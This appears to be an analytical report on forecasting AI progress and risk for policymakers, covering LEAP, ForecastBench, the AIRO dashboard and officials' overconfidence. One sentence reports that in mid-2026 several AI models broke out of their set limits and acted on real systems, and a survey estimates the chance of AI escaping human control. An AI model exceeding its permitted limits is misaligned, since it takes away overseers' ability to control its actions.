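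This may be less of an underestimate than it looks, because the question requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. Without them, the answer is "No". If people solve the problem with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require a solution to have been in print for at least two years and to have won general acceptance among mathematicians before it can earn the prize. The one earlier prize came seven years after publication. A similar delay now would last until 2033.

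FRI could accept an earlier statement from the institute, since the question refers to reports of a solution and not the award of a prize. If FRI waits for formal acceptance, the answer for the end of 2027 will be "No", even though AI solved a problem in 2026. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, gave only 2% for 2027 because he had read the two-year rule. A "No" would give him an excellent score for understanding the prize rules, but his 2% would have badly misled an official who read it as a forecast about AI's mathematical ability.

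The 20% for 2030 is ambiguous for the same reason. A forecaster who saw a 40% chance that AI would solve a problem in time, and a 50% chance that the institute would then accept the solution by the deadline, should have answered 20%. Mayland suspected that the rules had lowered other people's forecasts, but the rules can't fully explain the low numbers. Todd also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

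If FRI counts the Navier–Stokes solution, the outcome won't prove that 20% was wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five, but it would be evidence about whom to trust. Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, so a "Yes" would double the odds in favour of his view over the median one, from even to 2 to 1 for someone who had thought the two equally credible. That is a worthwhile update, but an official would need many more questions, preferably on different subjects, before relying on it.

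Wording caused a bigger problem with LEAP's question about rapid progress. Experts predicted a share of the panel's votes, but FRI first reported their answers as probabilities. The two can differ widely. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expects 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 15% to call it rapid if it isn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 21.5%, more than twice the expert's probability. FRI has corrected its paper and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, but the corrections can't recover the experts' probabilities, and some experts may also have misread the question as asking for a probability. FRI dropped another question, about AI in schools, because panelists had understood it in opposite ways.

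FRI responds to doubts about accuracy by arguing that scoring forecasts shows how far to trust each group. *Introducing LEAP* lists accountability among the panel's principles, meaning that the forecasts are specific enough for people to check whose prove most accurate. On this view, even the underestimates are useful, because officials who know that a group has underestimated progress can adjust for it. That is a good reason to keep scoring, but a known bias is hard to adjust for because forecasters may correct it themselves. Todd says he had expected progress to fall back towards its slower pre-2024 trend, and had corrected this by the end of 2025. If the panelists have done the same, officials who adjust their new forecasts would overcorrect.

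### Forecasts made by AI models

AI models can also make forecasts, much more cheaply than a panel of people. FRI tests them on ForecastBench, which compares their accuracy with that of superforecasters. Its questions are drawn either from regularly updated figures such as share prices (dataset questions) or from prediction platforms (market questions). In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

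"Statistically indistinguishable" means the data can't rule out equal accuracy, which is weaker than showing that accuracy is equal. FRI also relies on a statistical adjustment to compare superforecasters' predictions, last collected in 2024, with newer AI forecasts on different questions. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, criticized the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project had found that teamwork makes forecasts more accurate. It also considered many of the questions too easy to answer from data. One market question was whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

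A more serious problem is that AI systems can see the market's price before they answer. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, which suggests that it mostly copied them. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked every ForecastBench entrant with enough resolved market questions and found that none had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So the best AI may well match superforecasters on these questions, but neither has shown that it can improve on the market.

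FRI has already used AI models to forecast much rarer events. In September 2026 it launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that takes the median forecast of four leading models. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives these figures for a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of humanity, beside the answers LEAP's experts had given to a similar question a few months earlier:

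| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models don't agree closely. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave 1.5%, lower than the LEAP experts' forecast, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Each model searches the web and explains its forecast. FRI's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says the dashboard runs weekly, which would be hard for a human panel to match, but frequent updates don't make a forecast for 2050 easier to check.

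ForecastBench provides little evidence about whether the models' 6% estimate for an AI catastrophe is better than the experts' 2%. A system can enter its main ranking 50 days after submitting forecasts, so the early scores depend on events only weeks away. For those events, a model can start from a recent figure or a market price. For an AI catastrophe, it has no past cases to count, and the closest thing to a market price is other people's guesses. A model that finds LEAP's forecasts online may also be influenced by them, so its agreement with the experts wouldn't be independent support.

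For a conditional forecast, FRI asked each model to assume that AI capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast. Under that assumption, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. As with LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress, the difference doesn't show how much a government would reduce the risk by slowing AI down. FRI's launch paper also includes preliminary forecasts under different policies, but ForecastBench can only score forecasts of what happens, not of what would have happened under a policy the government didn't choose.

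## Whether officials can use probabilities, and what governments did after ACE

An accurate forecast is of no use if officials misunderstand it or their agencies ignore it. In experiments, national security officials reasoned sensibly with probabilities they were given, but were poor at producing their own. Governments have had several forecasting platforms to draw on since ACE, but there is very little public evidence that the forecasts changed a decision.

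### Giving officials numbers instead of words

Many people in intelligence work distrust numerical probabilities because they worry that an official who reads "65%" will mistake a judgment for a measurement and take risks too readily. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood.

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this worry on 407 officials at two US military colleges, mostly lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents. In one experiment the officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by Islamic State in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected compound, and others read that there was a 65% chance. They then rated their support for acting and their support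 for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

Giving officials probabilities as numbers rather than words didn't make them more willing to act. One group of 208 considered a hostage raid, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces, and numbers made no significant difference to their overall support for acting. They generally supported operations with good odds and opposed those with bad odds. Another 199 officials considered only the hostage raid. Their average support for the raid was lower with numbers than with words (4.52 versus 5.33), and their average support for waiting was higher (4.11 versus 3.14).

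It isn't clear that the numbers made anyone think harder, because the two versions of the raid may have conveyed different risks. One version called harm to civilians "unlikely" and the other gave it a 35% chance, but people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, according to an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite. Readers of the numerical version may therefore have been reacting to what looked like a greater danger, even though the other readers had a scale showing where each phrase belonged. If so, that favours using numbers, since an analyst who means 35% and writes "unlikely" has misled the reader. Analysts can also multiply numbers, which they can't do with "likely" and "very likely". If there is a 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of getting them out alive if they are, the raid has a 52% chance of success.

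Officials did worse when they had to produce the numbers. In a second experiment, the group of 208 answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven set phrases. Those who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used phrases, because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was 6% or 8% with two other methods of converting the phrases into numbers. Much of it came from the least accurate participants. Without the bottom quarter, the gap fell from 14% to 5%, and among the more accurate half there was no significant difference.

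### How overconfident officials are

A much larger study suggests the problem is widespread. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chance that statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

Statements that officials rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Those answers would average a Brier score of 0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 = 0.354, slightly worse than picking probabilities at random. Across all numerical answers, the average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Making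 every answer less certain would have improved the scores of 96% of them.

The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average answers should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions the sums averaged 110%. An agency that asks some staff for the chance that a safeguard will fail should therefore ask others for the chance that it will work, and check whether the answers add up to 100%.

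Some officials first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the score is still worse than they would have got by answering 50% every time. Each official took the survey only once, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasts.

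The officials gave quick answers to survey questions that were mostly about facts, though they were even more overconfident on the questions about the future. Analysts with more time may do better. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, in which the analysts were underconfident. So the survey results are better evidence about officials' intuitions than about finished intelligence reports. They do support giving officials other people's forecasts rather than having them rely on their own hunches.

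Friedman advises officials to treat a 90% judgment, their own or someone else's, as closer to 60%. That is sensible when an adviser has no track record, but it would be a mistake with a forecaster known to be well calibrated. Officials therefore need to see a forecaster's track record along with the probability.

### What officials think about losing control of AI

Officials are willing to put numbers on AI risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026, 87% of them current or former US government staff. Two of the four authors work at FRI. The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

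Nobody has scored these forecasts, and Friedman's results are a reason not to rely on them much. The researchers recruited through professional networks, and about a third of the 350 people they invited completed the survey, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. Scoring may be hard even in ten years, because people could disagree about what counts as operating outside human control. They could already disagree about whether the events of July and August 2026 count, when several AI models broke out of the limits set for them and acted on real computer systems.

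The survey is more useful as evidence about institutions. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. Yet respondents wrote that the government had no threshold or process for turning a warning sign into a decision. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose laws and regulations, neither of which better forecasts would fix.

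### Government platforms after ACE

The US intelligence community's classified prediction market continued after ACE ended but closed in 2020. *Keeping Score*, a 2021 paper by Michael Horowitz and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, urged the US government to make more use of crowd forecasting. Horowitz then worked with Samotin and Friedman on the 2022 interview study of why intelligence agencies had not put such forecasts into their reports. Their interviewees blamed bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and ignorance of what the platforms could do.

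More accurate forecasts wouldn't necessarily overcome any of these obstacles. A market that produces its own forecasts competes with the offices that write assessments, and the more accurate it is, the more awkward it becomes for them. Inability to use probabilities is a weaker explanation for the lack of interest, since the officials in the hostage experiment used them readily once they had them. But those officials were students considering a case, with no policy of their own to defend.

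Britain started an internal forecasting platform called Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020. A year later, The Economist reported that 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts on it. That is about eight each, which is evidence of some willingness to take part, but not of whether ministers used the results.

Another American platform, INFER, began in 2020 at Georgetown University as Foretell. It moved to the University of Maryland and then to RAND, which renamed it the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The platform collects forecasts from the public on technology and security. All three hosts are research organisations, so someone still has to pass the forecasts to the officials who make decisions.

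### Has forecasting improved any decisions?

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued that philanthropists should stop funding forecasting. He estimates that forecasting has received nearly $100 million from donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does most good. Other projects backed by the movement have prevented malaria deaths or freed hens from cages, but Abramovitch sees no case where forecasts led to demonstrably better decisions. He thinks the movement keeps funding forecasting because it is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

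Forecasts that cost $100 million and informed $100 billion of public spending would pay for themselves if they made that spending 0.1% more valuable. But the same calculation could justify almost anything that governments might read, and it doesn't show that the improvement happened. An organiser of the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results, said in the debate that she knew of no randomised trials of the question, though she was working on one.

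Adam Siegel largely agrees that forecasts haven't changed decisions, but he blames the organisations that received them. His companies, Inkling Markets and Cultivate Labs, have run forecasting platforms for more than 150 businesses, government agencies and think tanks. Siegel says clients left because too few employees took part or because leaders ignored the results, never because the forecasts were inaccurate. Acting on a forecast could mean admitting a mistake or giving up some control, and employees saw little reason to keep forecasting for managers who weren't listening.

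This account fits what the intelligence professionals told Samotin and colleagues, but it comes from Siegel, who sells the platforms and hasn't published the forecasts or their scores. Even if the forecasts were accurate, following them might not have led to better decisions. A company may know that a product will probably launch late and have no good way to speed it up.

Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, replied to Abramovitch that much of FRI's influence is confidential. He says FRI has advised senior US national security officials and has informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards to adopt as their models become more capable. It has also presented to, or is in contact with, the Congressional Budget Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. FRI shows its funders details of these cases, but the public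 can't check them.

A briefing shows that an agency was willing to listen, and a citation shows that someone found a forecast worth repeating, but neither shows that the forecast changed a decision. Rosenberg points out that the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned to inform their AI policy, cites FRI's research, as do some RAND reports. Those citations are public and put forecasts in front of officials, who could still read them without changing any policy.

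The clearest public example of a forecast changing a decision involves the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Participants in the XPT had expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Rosenberg says this helped persuade the funder to invite proposals for better benchmarks, and the funder cites the tournament in its public explanation. But FRI was only part of the inspiration, and Coefficient Giving also commissions research from FRI, so it was a more receptive audience than most government departments.

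Rosenberg accepts that saying a forecast "informed" a policy isn't enough. He also concedes that FRI still struggles to identify accurate forecasters on AI and to fit conditional policy forecasts to what decision-makers need. He thinks FRI should be judged like a think tank or a source of public data, whose benefits are real but hard to trace. The comparison is fair, but judging FRI this way also makes failure hard to detect. A department could provide better evidence by recording its plans before it saw a forecast and its actions afterwards, then releasing both records once the matter was no longer sensitive.

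### Proposed remedies

Siegel now puts forecasts inside a broader analysis of a few possible futures and the decisions each would require. He has found that senior people think in these terms and that a lone figure such as 63% makes little impression on them. Tetlock and Scoblic's clusters of short-run questions rest on a similar idea. Siegel thinks his approach makes forecasts harder to ignore, though he doesn't claim it removes the incentive to ignore them. With a long narrative, a leader who dislikes the 63% can also focus on the scenario in which the event doesn't happen.

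He also wants research on getting leaders to agree in advance how a forecast will change what they do. Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of a $15 billion disaster by two-thirds. If that chance is 10% without the safeguard, buying it reduces expected losses by $1 billion, so it is worth buying at any chance above 10%. An agency could promise to buy it whenever the forecast goes above that level.

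But the promise to act on a forecast can make the forecast wrong. Suppose the chance of disaster is 12% without the safeguard and 4% with it. Forecasters who expect the agency to buy the safeguard should say 4%. That is below the threshold, so the agency won't buy it, and the chance will be 12%. The agency can avoid this by asking for the chance of disaster without the safeguard, but if it then buys the safeguard, nobody can score that forecast.

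The agency would also have to choose its forecasters in advance. In the XPT, a 1% threshold for the chance of extinction caused by AI would have fallen between the AI experts' median forecast and the superforecasters', so the choice of group would have determined whether the threshold was met.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, told the June 2026 conference that researchers often start from the academic literature, when they should start from "questions that policymakers actually care about", according to Harvard Kennedy School. This would help with the poor fit that Rosenberg describes. But officials often care about things too vague to score, and they may not ask about a danger they haven't noticed or a policy they would rather not reopen. Some of their questions are also secret. Rosenberg expects AI models to help with that, because officials could give a model confidential documents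 along with the exact question. Outsiders then couldn't check the question or the answer.

Juliette Kayyem, the former homeland security official who spoke at the same conference, wants forecasts to take her only "up to the point of decision." A person should then exercise judgment and take responsibility before anyone carries out a consequential decision. This matters most when an AI model makes the forecast, because nobody can hold a model accountable. This approach also leaves officials free to ignore forecasts for the reasons Siegel describes, and their own judgment may be badly overconfident. An agency could require officials who override a forecast to record their own probability and their reasons, so that someone could later score both probabilities. Officials would gain little by agreeing to this, for the same reason that Tetlock's well-known experts avoid giving numbers.
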